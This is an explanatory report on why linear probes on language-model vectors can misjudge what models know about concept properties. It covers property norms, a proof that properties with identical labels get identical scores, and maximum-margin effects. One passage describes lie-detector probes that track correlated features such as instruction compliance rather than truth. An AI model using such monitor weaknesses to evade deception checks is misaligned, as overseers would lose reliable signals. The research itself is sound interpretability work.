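# Why probing classifiers can fail to test what language models know about the properties of concepts

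## What does a probing classifier measure, and where do its property labels come from?

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from the internal computations of a neural network. The networks here are language models, which learn from large amounts of text, mostly by predicting missing or upcoming words. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model has learned that robins can fly and penguins cannot. They can check its output, for instance whether it gives "A robin can fly" a higher probability than "A penguin can fly". They can also use a probe on the numbers that the model computes for "robin" and "penguin" on the way to its output, to test whether those numbers separate things that fly from things that don't.

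Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, says the basic idea is simple but mostly discusses what can go wrong with it. One problem is with the labels. Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022), in *COMPS*, a paper on what language models know about everyday things, point out that many properties in the usual datasets belong to exactly the same things, so a probe can't tell those properties apart. How much this matters depends on the probe's input and on who decided which things have each property.

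### From a word to a yes or no

Inside a language model, words are vectors, that is, lists of numbers. Older systems such as word2vec and GloVe store one fixed vector per word, often 300 numbers long. Newer ones such as BERT and GPT-2 compute a fresh vector for each word in each sentence, so that "bat" comes out differently next to "cave" and next to "baseball". They do this again at every layer, a layer being one stage of the computation. Any of these vectors counts as a representation of the word. Nobody can look down the list and spot the number for flying, which is why researchers leave the search to a classifier. In its plain version the procedure goes like this:

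1. Choose a set of concepts, a concept being a kind of thing that a noun names (robin, penguin, table), and record the model's vector $h(c)$ for each concept $c$. The model itself stays unchanged from here on.
2. Choose a property, something true or false of each concept, and attach a label $y(c)$ to every concept: 1 if it has the property and 0 if it does not. For "can fly", robin gets 1 and penguin gets 0.
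3. Train a classifier on some of the concepts to predict the label from the vector. The usual choice is logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds everything up and squeezes the sum into a probability:

$$p(c) = \sigma(w \cdot h(c) + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

4. Run the trained classifier on the remaining concepts, count a probability above one half as a "yes", and compare the answers with the labels.

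Training in step 3 adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the fliers get probabilities near 1 and the rest get probabilities near 0. This places a flat boundary in the space of vectors, with the predicted fliers on one side. The labels from step 2 are the only part of the procedure that specifies flying as the property. To probe for "is a bird" instead, a researcher would replace that column of ones and zeros and keep the rest of the procedure the same.

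Step 4 is important because a dataset of this kind has a few hundred concepts and each vector has hundreds of numbers, so a logistic regression can fit almost any labels on the concepts it trains on. Lucy and Gauthier (2017), in *Are distributional representations ready for the real world?*, call their own classifiers extremely prone to overfitting, since most properties belong to only a handful of concepts. To reduce overfitting, they penalize large weights. There are also too few concepts to set many aside for testing, so researchers hold out different concepts in turn. In leave-one-out testing, they train the probe on all concepts but one, test it on that one, and repeat this for every concept. In five-fold cross-validation, they do the same with a fifth of the concepts at a time.

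A probe's score depends on four things: the model ($f$ in Belinkov's notation), the probe ($g$), the dataset used to train the model, and the dataset used to train and test the probe. The score is commonly reported as a fact about the model alone. When probes are used to study properties, the problem comes from the probing dataset.

### What the score says

The two usual scores are accuracy and F1. If 10 of 100 test concepts can fly, a probe that always answers "no" has an accuracy of 90 percent, even though it identifies none of the 10. A probe that answers "yes" to 12 concepts and correctly identifies 8 of the 10 has an accuracy of 94 percent (8 correct yeses and 86 correct noes), which is only slightly higher.

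F1 ignores the correct noes. It combines precision, the share of the yeses that are right (8 of 12), with recall, the share of the fliers that the probe caught (8 of 10):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \cdot 8}{2 \cdot 8 + 4 + 2} \approx 0.73$$

Most property studies prefer F1 because a probe that always answers "no" gets an F1 of 0. But F1 still depends on how many concepts have the property. A probe that answers "yes" to everything gets an F1 of 0.18 when 10 of 100 concepts have the property and 0.67 when 50 do. *Cracking the Contextual Commonsense Code* (Da and Kasai, 2019) therefore isn't quite right to justify using F1 on the grounds that it is unaffected by imbalance in the dataset. An F1 score needs a baseline, just as an accuracy does. A property is decodable from the representations when a probe predicts it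 better than some stated baseline.

When a property can be decoded from a model's vectors, researchers usually go further and claim that the model encodes the property or has learned it. Belinkov collects the wordings they use. When Conneau and colleagues probed sentence vectors in 2018, they took success to mean that the model was "storing readable tense information". Other groups wrote about the quality of a representation or the extractability of the information in it, mostly without defining these terms. Many also took a low score as a sign that the information is absent. Derby, Miller and Devereux (2021), in *Representation and Pre-Activation of Lexical-Semantic Knowledge in Neural Language Models*, do not draw that conclusion, because a linear probe may miss a property that the vectors encode nonlinearly.

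A more careful version of the claim comes from information theory. In this version, training a probe estimates the mutual information between the representation and the property, which is how much knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the label. Mutual information measures statistical association, regardless of why the association exists.

Researchers prefer linear probes because a more powerful classifier could learn to compute the property from partial information in the vector. Its success would then be evidence about the classifier more than about the model. Linear probes also suit a popular hypothesis that models represent such properties as directions in the space of vectors. *Activations as Features* (2025), a study of automatic essay scoring, states only that "it is hoped" that this hypothesis holds.

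### Where the labels come from

For everyday concepts, the property labels (1 if the concept has the property, 0 if it doesn't) nearly always come from property norms, which are datasets that psychologists build by asking people to write down what is true of each concept. The McRae norms, published in 2005, were the standard set for many years. They cover 541 concepts, with answers from 725 participants. Thirty people saw each concept, and the norms include a property for that concept if at least 5 of them mentioned it.

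Most of the probing work uses a successor from Cambridge, which *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms* (Devereux, Tyler and colleagues, 2013) describes. It covers 638 concepts, with properties supplied by 123 native speakers of British English, who worked online and were paid £6 for a session of 30 concepts. Participants gave at least five properties for each concept, each time choosing a relation from a menu ("is", "has", "does", "made of", or an open slot) and completing the phrase. Thirty people saw each concept. For "turtle", 23 wrote that it has a shell, 10 that it is a reptile, and one that it is cold-blooded.

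The raw answers needed a lot of tidying, which the Cambridge group did partly with software and partly by hand. They merged different wordings of one idea, so "lives in the sea", "lives in the ocean" and "is marine" became a single property. They also split compound answers, so "has a long neck" also counted as "has a neck". As a result, some broad properties automatically apply to every concept that has a narrower one. The published norms include only properties that at least two people produced.

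A zero in such a dataset therefore means only that hardly anyone mentioned the property, which may still be true of the concept. *A Property Induction Framework for Neural Language Models* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) added missing entries for 521 of the concepts in the Cambridge norms, producing a dataset called XCSLB. *COMPS* reports that XCSLB has 3,645 properties, while *A Property Induction Framework* reports 3,735, with 23,107 true concept-property pairs. By the second set of figures, a property is true of about six concepts on average, and only about 1.2 percent of the cells in the table contain a 1.

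Checking every pairing of a concept with a property takes the most work in making norms, and language models have recently begun to do it. In *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) collected lists of properties from people, then had two models judge the millions of pairings that nobody had listed. This raised the average number of properties per concept from about 20 to about 700. For example, people list "has a long neck" for giraffes and swans but not for beer bottles, though most agree when asked that it is true of beer bottles too.

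The finished product is a table with a row for each concept and a column for each property. The following five-by-five corner is an illustration, with common knowledge supplying the entries:

| | can fly | is a bird | is an animal | can breathe | is made of wood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| penguin | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| butterfly | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| table | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
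| kettle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A property's column is the only information about the property that a probe gets from its labels. The set of concepts with a 1 in the column is the property's extension. Here the extension of "can fly" is robin and butterfly, and the extension of "is a bird" is robin and penguin. "Is an animal" and "can breathe" mean different things but are coextensive, meaning they have the same extension, so their columns are identical.

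Psychologists who collect norms value this kind of overlap. Devereux and colleagues explain that a category forms when a set of properties reliably occurs together. For example, a swan is recognisably a bird because it has wings and feathers, lays eggs, flies and nests. They added concepts so that each one would have a close relative on the list (the older norms had only one flower, the dandelion), and they present their dataset's tighter categories as an advantage over the McRae norms. Researchers later trained probes on these norms to test properties one at a time, although the norms were designed to bring out how properties cluster.

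### Who has probed for properties, and what the probe saw

Probing is still in common use. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) calls linear probing a standard tool and notes that studies typically train one probe per concept, using "concept" for what this report calls a property. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) trains linear probes to recover a sentence's subject, verb and object from a language model's vector for the closing full stop. Neither paper takes its labels from property norms. The studies that did are fewer and older, and they differ in whether the classifier's input named the property.

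The earliest probing classifiers received only the vector of the concept word as input. Rubinstein, Levi, Schwartz and Rappoport used such vectors to predict properties in 2015. Sommerauer (2020) reports in *Why is penguin more similar to polar bear than to sea gull?* that categories such as "is an animal" were easier to predict than attributes, most of which were physical. Lucy and Gauthier then trained one logistic regression for each of 775 properties in the Cambridge norms, using fixed GloVe and word2vec vectors for the nouns. They used leave-one-out testing to set the penalty on the weights, but do not state that the F1 scores they report come from held-out concepts.

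Derby and colleagues moved to models that process whole sentences, GPT-2 and an older recurrent network, and still kept the property out of the input. For each concept word, they drew up to 500 sentences from a corpus, recorded the model's vector at that word in each sentence, and averaged the vectors. They used the same averaged vector for every property, although some sentences about robins will have mentioned flying. They also built a second set of vectors from the position just before the concept word, where the model hasn't yet received the word and can only predict it.

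Da and Kasai instead turned each pairing into a sentence, such as "A shirt is made of cotton", ran it through BERT, and gave the classifier BERT's vector for the whole sentence. They still trained a separate logistic regression for each property, with leave-one-out testing. They do not specify what input the GloVe baseline received, so part of BERT's large lead over GloVe might come from a difference in input.

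Forbes, Holtzman and Choi (2019), in *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?*, also put the property into the input, with sentences like "An accordion is squishy." They trained a single classifier to judge all pairings of 514 objects with 50 properties, and their GloVe version received the vectors of both words. With BERT, they retrained the entire model along with the classifier because they found this vital for good performance. *COMPS* lists the study among the probing work, but a probe in the strict sense leaves the model unchanged.

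When the input names the property, "A robin can breathe" and "A robin is an animal" produce different vectors, and each vector may carry some information about how well the noun and property fit together. The probes for "can breathe" and "is an animal" use the same vectors if the input is only the noun.

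## Why do properties that always occur together get the same probe score?

When a probe's input is only the noun, two properties that apply to exactly the same concepts give it identical training data. Misra and colleagues give this as a reason for not using probes in *COMPS*. In their dataset, every concept that has one of the properties of being an animal, being able to breathe and being able to grow also has the other two. A model could know well which things are animals and know almost nothing about breathing. Probing its vectors would still "yield the exact same result" for each property, so researchers would overestimate the model's knowledge of some properties and underestimate its knowledge of others.

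This differs from the more familiar complaint that a probe has detected the wrong property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, gives the example of a probe for part of speech that succeeds by detecting how common a word is, since the two are correlated. Part of speech is the right property for that probe to detect, but nothing in the labels makes either breathing or being an animal the right one.

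### The proof

Let $C$ be the set of concepts in the dataset and $y_p(c)$ the label of concept $c$ for property $p$, with $h(c)$ the concept's vector as before. Everything that a probe for $p$ trains on, and everything that researchers test it on, comes from one collection of pairs:

$$D_p = \{(h(c),\, y_p(c)) : c \in C\}$$

Now take a second property $q$ with the same extension, so that $y_q(c) = y_p(c)$ for every concept in $C$.

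1. The vector $h(c)$ does not depend on the property, and the labels are equal. Hence $D_p = D_q$.
2. Split the concepts into training and test concepts in the same way for both properties, and start the training procedure $A$ from the same random seed $s$ (the number that fixes its random choices). The same procedure on the same data returns the same classifier:

$$g_p = A(D_p^{\text{train}}, s) = A(D_q^{\text{train}}, s) = g_q$$

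3. The two classifiers give the same answers on the test concepts, and the correct answers are the same too. Accuracy, F1 and any other score calculated from answers and labels are therefore equal.

In the five-row table above, the columns for "is an animal" and "can breathe" are both 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, so the two probes are trained on the same labels and end up with the same weights. A researcher could not tell from the trained probe which property it was for. The score depends only on a property's extension, the set of concepts that have it, so properties with the same extension get the same score.

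The condition about the split and the seed only makes the equality exact. Leave-one-out testing involves no choice of split, and logistic regression with the usual penalty on squared weights has a single best solution, so the seed hardly matters either. If different seeds give 0.91 for one property and 0.92 for the other, the gap comes from the seeds, and training the probe for "can breathe" twice with different seeds could produce a similar gap.

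None of these steps depends on what the model knows about the property. Suppose somebody coins the verb "to florp" and stipulates that the animals in the dataset florp and nothing else does. A probe for florping will score exactly as well as a probe for breathing, even on a model that finished training before the word existed. Nobody would take that score as evidence that the model knows which things florp, and it is no better evidence that the model knows which things breathe.

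### Do the premises hold?

The proof's first premise is that the input names only the concept. Of the three probing studies that Misra and colleagues criticise, only the one by Derby and colleagues meets this premise, so the proof as it stands applies only to that study. Forbes and colleagues and Da and Kasai also put the property in the input, so in their studies $D_p$ and $D_q$ differ and the scores can differ as well.

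That doesn't solve the problem for the other two. The vector for "A robin can breathe" still carries information about robins, so a classifier trained only on sentences ending in "can breathe" can do well by sorting the nouns into animals and everything else. The scores could then differ without either one measuring what the model knows about breathing. Misra and colleagues also propose putting the property into words as a remedy, but they train no classifier. They instead compare the probabilities that the model gives to the property phrase after each of two nouns.

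The second premise is that the labels agree on every concept. In the original Cambridge norms, participants had listed "can breathe" for only 6 of the 152 animals. Its column became identical to the one for "is an animal" only after researchers filled in the missing entries by hand. Earlier studies, including those by Lucy and Gauthier and by Da and Kasai, used the norms without these additions and treated every unlisted pairing as false. A column with six ones differs from a complete "is an animal" column on 146 concepts, so those studies could well have found different scores for the two properties. But the difference would have come from what participants happened to mention, and the labels would have penalised a model for treating the other 146 animals as breathing things. Correcting the labels makes the problem worse in this example, because the two columns become identical, as they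 should have been from the start.

Plants grow too, so the perfect match between growing and being an animal must come from the choice of concepts or from gaps that remain in the labels.

The third premise is about what knowledge means: a model can know one of two coextensive properties without knowing the other. Someone could deny this and say that knowing which things breathe is just separating the right concepts from the rest. On that view, the equal scores are correct because the model knows both properties equally well. But the view also implies that the model knows which things florp, which is hard to accept.

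On the ordinary view, a person can know one of two claims without knowing the other, even if the two are always true together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) collects cases in which people believe one claim but not another, although the two cannot differ in truth. For example, woodchucks and whistle-pigs are the same animal. It is trivial that all woodchucks are woodchucks, but a person might have to learn from a zoologist that all woodchucks are whistle-pigs. People are also more likely to expect success when told of a 40 percent chance of succeeding than when told of a 60 percent chance of failing.

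This applies to language models whether or not they have beliefs. A model may give "A snail is an animal" a much higher probability than "A kettle is an animal", but give "A snail can breathe" no higher probability than "A kettle can breathe". The model then treats the two properties differently, but the probe score would be the same if it didn't.

### Larger probes, more layers, larger models

None of the usual improvements helps while the premises hold, because each of them changes $h$ or $A$ for both properties at once.

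A more powerful probe is the obvious thing to try. Belinkov describes an argument by Pimentel and colleagues that researchers should use the most complex probe available, since it gives the best estimate of how much information the vectors contain about a property. At the limit, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), an arbitrarily powerful probe measures the mutual information between the vector $V$ and the label $Y$:

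$$I(Y; V) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid V)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the vector, and $H(Y \mid V)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If two labels have the same value for every concept, they have the same $H(Y)$ and $H(Y \mid V)$, and therefore the same mutual information. A better probe estimates this shared value more accurately. Voita and Titov's alternative, which Belinkov also covers, measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to somebody who already has the vectors, and this number is also the same for identical labels.

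Probing more layers has the same result. Researchers often train a probe at every layer and plot the scores to see where in the model a property becomes decodable. Coextensive properties have identical curves, so the plot that shows where it becomes decodable that robins breathe also shows where it becomes decodable that they are animals. A larger model may have higher scores at every layer, but the scores rise equally for both properties, even if the larger model has learned a great deal about breathing and the smaller one had learned nothing.

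Methods that learn without labels, such as sparse autoencoders, face the same problem. A sparse autoencoder is a network that trains only on a model's vectors and rewrites them as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested such methods alongside probes in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They state that no method, with labels or without, can be expected to disentangle two completely correlated concepts (properties, in the terms used here) without further assumptions. Somebody also has to decide what a feature stands for, and a feature that is active for all the animals and nothing else matches the "can breathe" column as well as it matches the "is an animal" column.

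The same difficulty affects a check that the philosopher Harding designed for interventions, which are experiments where researchers deliberately change a model's representation and observe the effect. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, recommends the check for cases where one vector may carry information about two properties. Researchers change the information about the first property and see whether a probe for the second still gives the same predictions. If it does, the two kinds of information are separable. But when the properties always occur together, the two probes are identical, so an intervention that disrupts one disrupts the other, regardless of how the model represents the properties.

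### Creatures with a heart and creatures with kidneys

A concept that has only one of the two properties would help. Whether such a concept exists depends on why the properties occur together, and philosophers have a standard pair of terms for this.

Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, uses "extension" for the class of all things that a general term is true of. His example is "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which are "perhaps alike in extension but unlike in meaning". A term's meaning is its intension. Bealer, in *Intensional entities*, explains the same example with sets. The set of creatures with kidneys and the set of creatures with hearts have the same members, so they are one set, but having a kidney and having a heart are two concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* traces the distinction through the Port-Royal Logic, Mill's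 "connotation" and "denotation", and Frege's *Sinn* and *Bedeutung* to Carnap, who settled on "intension" and "extension".

In these terms, a column of labels records a property's extension but not its intension. It records only part of the extension, because Quine's class includes everything that has the property, while a dataset covers a few hundred kinds of thing. Two properties can therefore apply to the same things in a dataset but to different things outside it. Growing and being an animal are one such pair, and a labelled row for "oak" would distinguish them because an oak grows but isn't an animal.

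Mueller and colleagues put the theoretical minimum needed to tell two properties apart at a couple of examples in which they do not occur together, but in practice it takes more. They generated sentences, controlling how often, for example, a positive tone occurred with a scientific topic. Their probes' performance held steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and got worse beyond it.

Some probes trained to detect truth or lies seem to have learned a feature that accompanies truth in the training data. Levinstein and Herrmann, whose experiment Yetman describes, trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the vectors of LLaMA, an early open model from Meta. The probes were right between 72 and 97 percent of the time on six datasets. Their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the statements, in some cases to below chance, and Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes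 had probably learned something that goes with truth only in the original datasets. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three datasets in which truth tends to occur without a feature that usually accompanies it. Many existing lie detectors followed that feature instead of truth. Examples include whether the model was complying with its instructions and how likely its response was. New data could expose the problem in both studies because a statement can be true without having the accompanying feature, or have the feature without being true.

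Having a heart and having kidneys are harder to separate. If every creature with a heart has kidneys, the two properties would have identical labels even in a dataset of every animal on Earth. Quine was wise to say "perhaps", since an insect has a tube that biologists call a heart, and whether it has kidneys depends on how loosely one uses the word. Breathing and being an animal raise a similar problem. A jellyfish takes in oxygen through its skin, so whether it counts as an exception depends mostly on what "breathe" means.

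Still, the match between having a heart and having kidneys rests on what Quine calls "accidental matters of fact", since evolution could have gone differently. Bealer points out that it is necessarily true that creatures with kidneys have kidneys, but not that creatures with hearts have kidneys. A possible creature could therefore have a heart without kidneys, even if no actual creature does. A researcher could describe such a creature to a language model, but the input would then be a description, so the experiment would no longer probe the vectors of ordinary nouns.

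Some pairs of properties can't be separated even by imagined examples. A flat shape with straight sides has three sides exactly when it has three corners, so no possible shape could have one property and lack the other. A person or a model could still be reliable about sides and unreliable about corners, but a probe on noun vectors could never detect this, whichever concepts its designers chose.

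### What the probe can still claim

A defender of probes can accept the whole proof and reply that nobody needs to make the claim it refutes. Yetman gives the best version of this reply, writing that "not all correlations are spurious." He argues that even if a probe for one property is really responding to another that occurs with it, the vectors still carry information about the first property indirectly, because knowing the vectors reduces uncertainty about that property. He compares this to vision, where cells in the first visual area of the brain respond to patterns of light on the retina, and the brain treats their activity as information about objects.

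The reply is even stronger for coextensive properties than for the loosely correlated ones Yetman has in mind. The vectors carry exactly as much information about breathing as about being an animal, so information alone gives no reason to say they are "really" about one rather than the other. Quine himself thought that for most purposes sameness of extension is "the nearest approximation to synonymy we need care about". And if the aim is to pick out nouns that name breathing things, a probe that detects animals will work perfectly well. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* says that a merely correlated signal may be acceptable for this kind of use if the correlation also holds in the data where people will apply the probe. That condition is always met for hearts and kidneys, but it was not met for the lie detectors.

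The reply is right about decodability. If a probe does well on concepts it was not trained on, the model's vectors separate one set of concepts from the rest, and the proof doesn't weaken that finding. Separating 152 animals from 369 other concepts is a real result for a model that has learned only from text.

But the reply does not cover the way these studies report their results, which is property by property. Yetman's comparison with vision depends on what the brain does with the activity of those cells. Likewise, a model might or might not use its information about animals to complete a sentence about breathing, and its probe score would be the same either way. The probe supports the claim that the vectors separate the set of animals from the rest. Researchers need other evidence to show that the model knows that animals can breathe, because breathing is only one of the many properties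 that pick out that set.

If a table lists separate probe scores for "is an animal", "can breathe" and "can grow", and the three properties have identical labels, it reports one finding three times. An average over all the properties then counts that finding three times, so a model whose vectors separate animals well will get a higher average than one whose vectors separate tools equally well.

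## What does a probe learn when two properties overlap only partly?

Most related properties are not coextensive. Having a tail goes with being an animal, but crabs and adult frogs have no tail. Take the 521 concepts of XCSLB, 152 of them animals, and suppose, purely for illustration, that 120 of the animals have a tail and nothing else does (never mind kites and aeroplanes). Suppose also that a probe for "has a tail" has learned nothing about tails. It answers "yes" to every animal and "no" to everything else:

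| | has a tail | has no tail |
|---|---|---|
| probe answers "yes" (the animals) | 120 | 32 |
| probe answers "no" (everything else) | 0 | 369 |

The probe is right about 489 of the 521 concepts, which gives it an accuracy of 93.9 percent and an F1 of 0.88. Always answering "no" would give 77.0 percent and an F1 of 0, so "has a tail" counts as decodable by either measure. Among the animals, though, the probe is right only 78.9 percent of the time, the same accuracy as answering "yes" for every animal without using the vectors.

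### How the exceptions set the score

Call the tested property $p$ and the correlated property $q$. An exception is a concept on which the two disagree, here an animal without a tail. Let $E$ be the set of exceptions among the concepts $C$. A probe that reads $q$ perfectly answers $y_q(c)$ for every concept. That answer is right about $p$ wherever the two labels agree and wrong on every exception, so

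$$\text{accuracy on } p = 1 - \frac{|E|}{|C|} = 1 - \frac{32}{521} \approx 0.939$$

With no exceptions the accuracy is 100 percent, which is the coextensive case again. F1 follows a similar rule. Every wrong "yes" is an exception and so is every concept that the probe misses, so if $k$ concepts have both properties,

$$F_1 = \frac{2k}{2k + |E|} = \frac{240}{240 + 32} \approx 0.88$$

Accuracy and F1 diverge for rare properties, and most properties in the norms are rare. Suppose $p$ belongs to 6 concepts and $q$ to the same 6 plus 10 others. A probe that detects $q$ instead of $p$ then has an accuracy of 98.1 percent on $p$ but an F1 of only 0.55. F1 therefore reveals this mistake better than accuracy does when the correlated property is much broader than the tested one. It helps little when the two properties belong to nearly the same number of concepts, as with tails and animals.

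Real probes make some errors in detecting $q$. An error on an ordinary concept makes the probe wrong about $p$ too, but an error on an exception makes it right about $p$. The probe's accuracy on $p$ therefore falls below the rule's by at most its error rate on $q$. An animal detector that is wrong about 2 percent of the concepts still predicts tails with at least 91.9 percent accuracy.

A probe with 500 correct answers (96 percent) has 11 more than the perfect animal detector, so it must be right about at least 11 of the 32 tailless animals. "Is an animal" therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the probe may be detecting a narrower property that still isn't having a tail. For example, if most of the tailless animals are insects and shellfish, a probe that detects backbones will classify most of them correctly without detecting tails.

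### When the right feature is enough and the probe uses another one too

Training penalises a probe for "has a tail" if it relies only on whether a concept is an animal, because the labels for the two properties differ on 32 concepts. But this penalty does not necessarily make the probe use only information about tails, even if the vectors contain that information clearly.

Earlier critics had pointed out that a probe will use a correlated feature if this improves its accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe may use one even when the right feature alone gives 100 percent accuracy.

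The proof concerns classifiers with the maximum margin. When a flat boundary separates the positive examples from the negative ones, many other boundaries usually do too, and training has to settle on one. The margin of a boundary is its distance from the nearest example. For weights $w$, examples $z_i$ and labels $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, with the boundary passing through the origin, it is

$$\text{margin}(w) = \min_i \frac{y_i\,(w \cdot z_i)}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

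A maximum-margin classifier uses the boundary for which this number is largest. Logistic regression learns nearly the same boundary, although it isn't defined that way. Once the training examples are perfectly separated, larger weights always lower the loss further, so under gradient descent the weights keep growing and their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier. A very weak penalty on large weights leads to the same direction.

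Perfect separation is normal for probes, because the vectors have so many numbers and the datasets so few examples. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes on an image classifier, using 100 pictures for each of 148 properties, and logistic regression separated the training pictures perfectly every time.

Four made-up concepts show the effect. The tested property is "can fly", $z_p$ is a feature for flying, and $z_m$ is a feature for being a bird. The last two columns give each concept's distance from the boundary, first for a probe that uses $z_p$ alone and then for one that weights both features equally.

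| | $z_p$ (flying) | $z_m$ (bird) | can fly | distance, $z_p$ alone | distance, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin | 1 | 1 | + | 1 | 1.41 |
| butterfly | 3 | −1 | + | 3 | 1.41 |
| table | −1 | −1 | − | 1 | 1.41 |
| penguin | −3 | 1 | − | 3 | 1.41 |

The flying feature alone separates the four concepts, since it is positive for the fliers and negative for the rest. Its margin is 1, the distance of robin and table from the boundary. Weighting the flying and bird features equally puts all four concepts at a distance of $2/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, the largest margin that any choice of weights can give. A maximum-margin probe for flying therefore puts half its weight on the bird feature.

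Both probes classify all four training concepts correctly, so the training data doesn't reveal the difference between them. They disagree on a moth at $(0.5, -1)$, which can fly but has a weaker flying feature. The probe that uses $z_p$ alone gets $0.5$ and answers "yes". The equal-weight probe adds $0.5$ and $-1$, gets $-0.5$ and wrongly answers "no" because the moth isn't a bird.

Being a bird and being able to fly are uncorrelated across these four concepts. A robin has both properties, a table has neither, and a butterfly and a penguin each have one. The agreement for robin and table is what matters, because those two concepts are nearest the boundary.

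Kumar and colleagues state this in general form in their Lemma 3.1. Suppose that a model's vectors are centred on zero and split neatly into features $z_p$, which change when the tested property changes, and other features $z_m$. Suppose also that $z_p$ alone separates the labels perfectly. The best probe that uses only $z_p$ has a few examples nearest its boundary. If $z_m$ also separates the labels of those examples, the maximum-margin probe will give $z_m$ a nonzero weight.

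The proof turns the boundary slightly. In the example, turning it by an angle $\theta$ gives $z_p$ the weight $\cos\theta$ and $z_m$ the weight $\sin\theta$. Robin and table are then $\cos\theta + \sin\theta$ from the boundary, and butterfly and penguin are $3\cos\theta - \sin\theta$ from it. At 10 degrees, the near pair's distance rises from 1 to 1.16, while the far pair's falls from 3 to 2.78. For a small turn, the nearest examples always move away from the boundary because the sine term adds much more to their distance than the change in the cosine term takes away. The distant examples may move closer, but they stay farther away than the nearest ones. Some small turn must therefore increase the margin, so the boundary based on $z_p$ alone does not have the largest possible margin.

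Kumar and colleagues show that when $z_p$ is a single number, the condition about the nearest examples is necessary as well as sufficient. Suppose the table also contains a bat at $(1, -1)$, which is as close to the boundary as the robin but is not a bird. Any weight on $z_m$, positive or negative, then brings either the robin or the bat closer to the boundary, so the best probe goes back to using $z_p$ alone. The butterfly and the penguin are also exceptions, but they are too far from the boundary to have this effect. One exception can therefore be enough to fix a probe if it lies close enough to the boundary, but people who compile a list of concepts don't know in advance where the boundary will run.

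The lemma guarantees only that the unwanted weight is not zero, so a weight of 0.001 would satisfy it. It also assumes that the two kinds of feature are already separate in the vectors, which is not true of the vectors of real language models. This assumption is meant to make the probe's task as easy as possible.

### Why broad properties have an advantage

How much unwanted weight a probe picks up depends partly on how widely the vectors vary along each feature. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show this by rewriting the usual penalty on squared weights. Let $\lambda_k$ be the variance of the vectors along direction $k$, and let $v_k$ be the influence that this direction has on the probe's output. With $\tau$ as the strength of the penalty, the probe pays

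$$\tau \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

If one direction has 25 times the variance of another, a probe can give it the same influence with a twenty-fifth of the squared weight, so a penalty on the sum of squared weights favours high-variance directions. The maximum-margin classifier has the same bias because it minimises the same sum. The difference between animals and artefacts is probably one of the largest among the vectors of everyday nouns, and the difference between animals with and without tails is surely smaller. If so, a probe for tails can use "is an animal" with much smaller weights than it would need to use tails. Studies that penalise large weights, as Lucy and Gauthier's did, would add to this problem.

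A probe can label the exceptions correctly in training without learning the property. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) examines classifiers that use the correlated feature for most examples and memorise the rest, using directions in the vector that are irrelevant noise. If the right feature is slightly noisy, a classifier that relies on it must memorise a constant fraction of all the examples. Relying on the correlated feature can take smaller weights overall, because the classifier then has to memorise only the exceptions. In the tail example, the probe would have to memorise 32 animals, and a vector with hundreds of numbers has ample room for this. These memorised answers don't help with a tailless animal that the probe did not train on.

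Holstege and colleagues simulated this situation with 1,000 training examples that had one right feature, one correlated feature on a scale five times as large, and many noise features. The correlated feature agreed with the label in 90 percent of the training examples and 50 percent of the test examples. An ordinary logistic regression relied heavily on the correlated feature, and its test accuracy fell as they added noise features. They then tried whitening, which rescales the vectors to vary equally in every direction and so removes the advantage of the larger scale. With whitening, test accuracy was nearly perfect as long as there were fewer noise features than examples, and it stayed well above the ordinary regression's when there were more.

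Whitening needs no labels for the correlated property, which makes it attractive for property norms, where nobody can list every property that might interfere. But when a dataset has about as many dimensions as examples, as is the case for probes on property norms, whitening amplifies noise in some directions. Holstege and colleagues needed a special estimate of the variances to limit this. Like the other improvements, whitening does nothing for coextensive properties.

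### Success without the feature

A probe that can score well by reading a correlated property should be able to do so even when the vectors don't encode the tested property. Kumar and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. They trained it to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, using only pairs whose second sentence contained no negation words such as "never" or "nothing". This training therefore did not require the model to represent negation. They then trained probes on its vectors to predict whether the second sentence contained a negation word.

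For these probes they built several datasets that differed in how often the labels for negation and contradiction agreed. Their $\kappa$ is the share of examples on which the two labels agree, so $1 - \kappa$ is the share of exceptions. At $\kappa = 0.5$, where knowing the contradiction label doesn't help predict negation, the probe's accuracy was about 50 percent, the same as guessing. Accuracy rose with $\kappa$, although the model and its training stayed the same. The exceptions rule predicts this, because a probe that predicted contradiction perfectly would score exactly $\kappa$ on negation.

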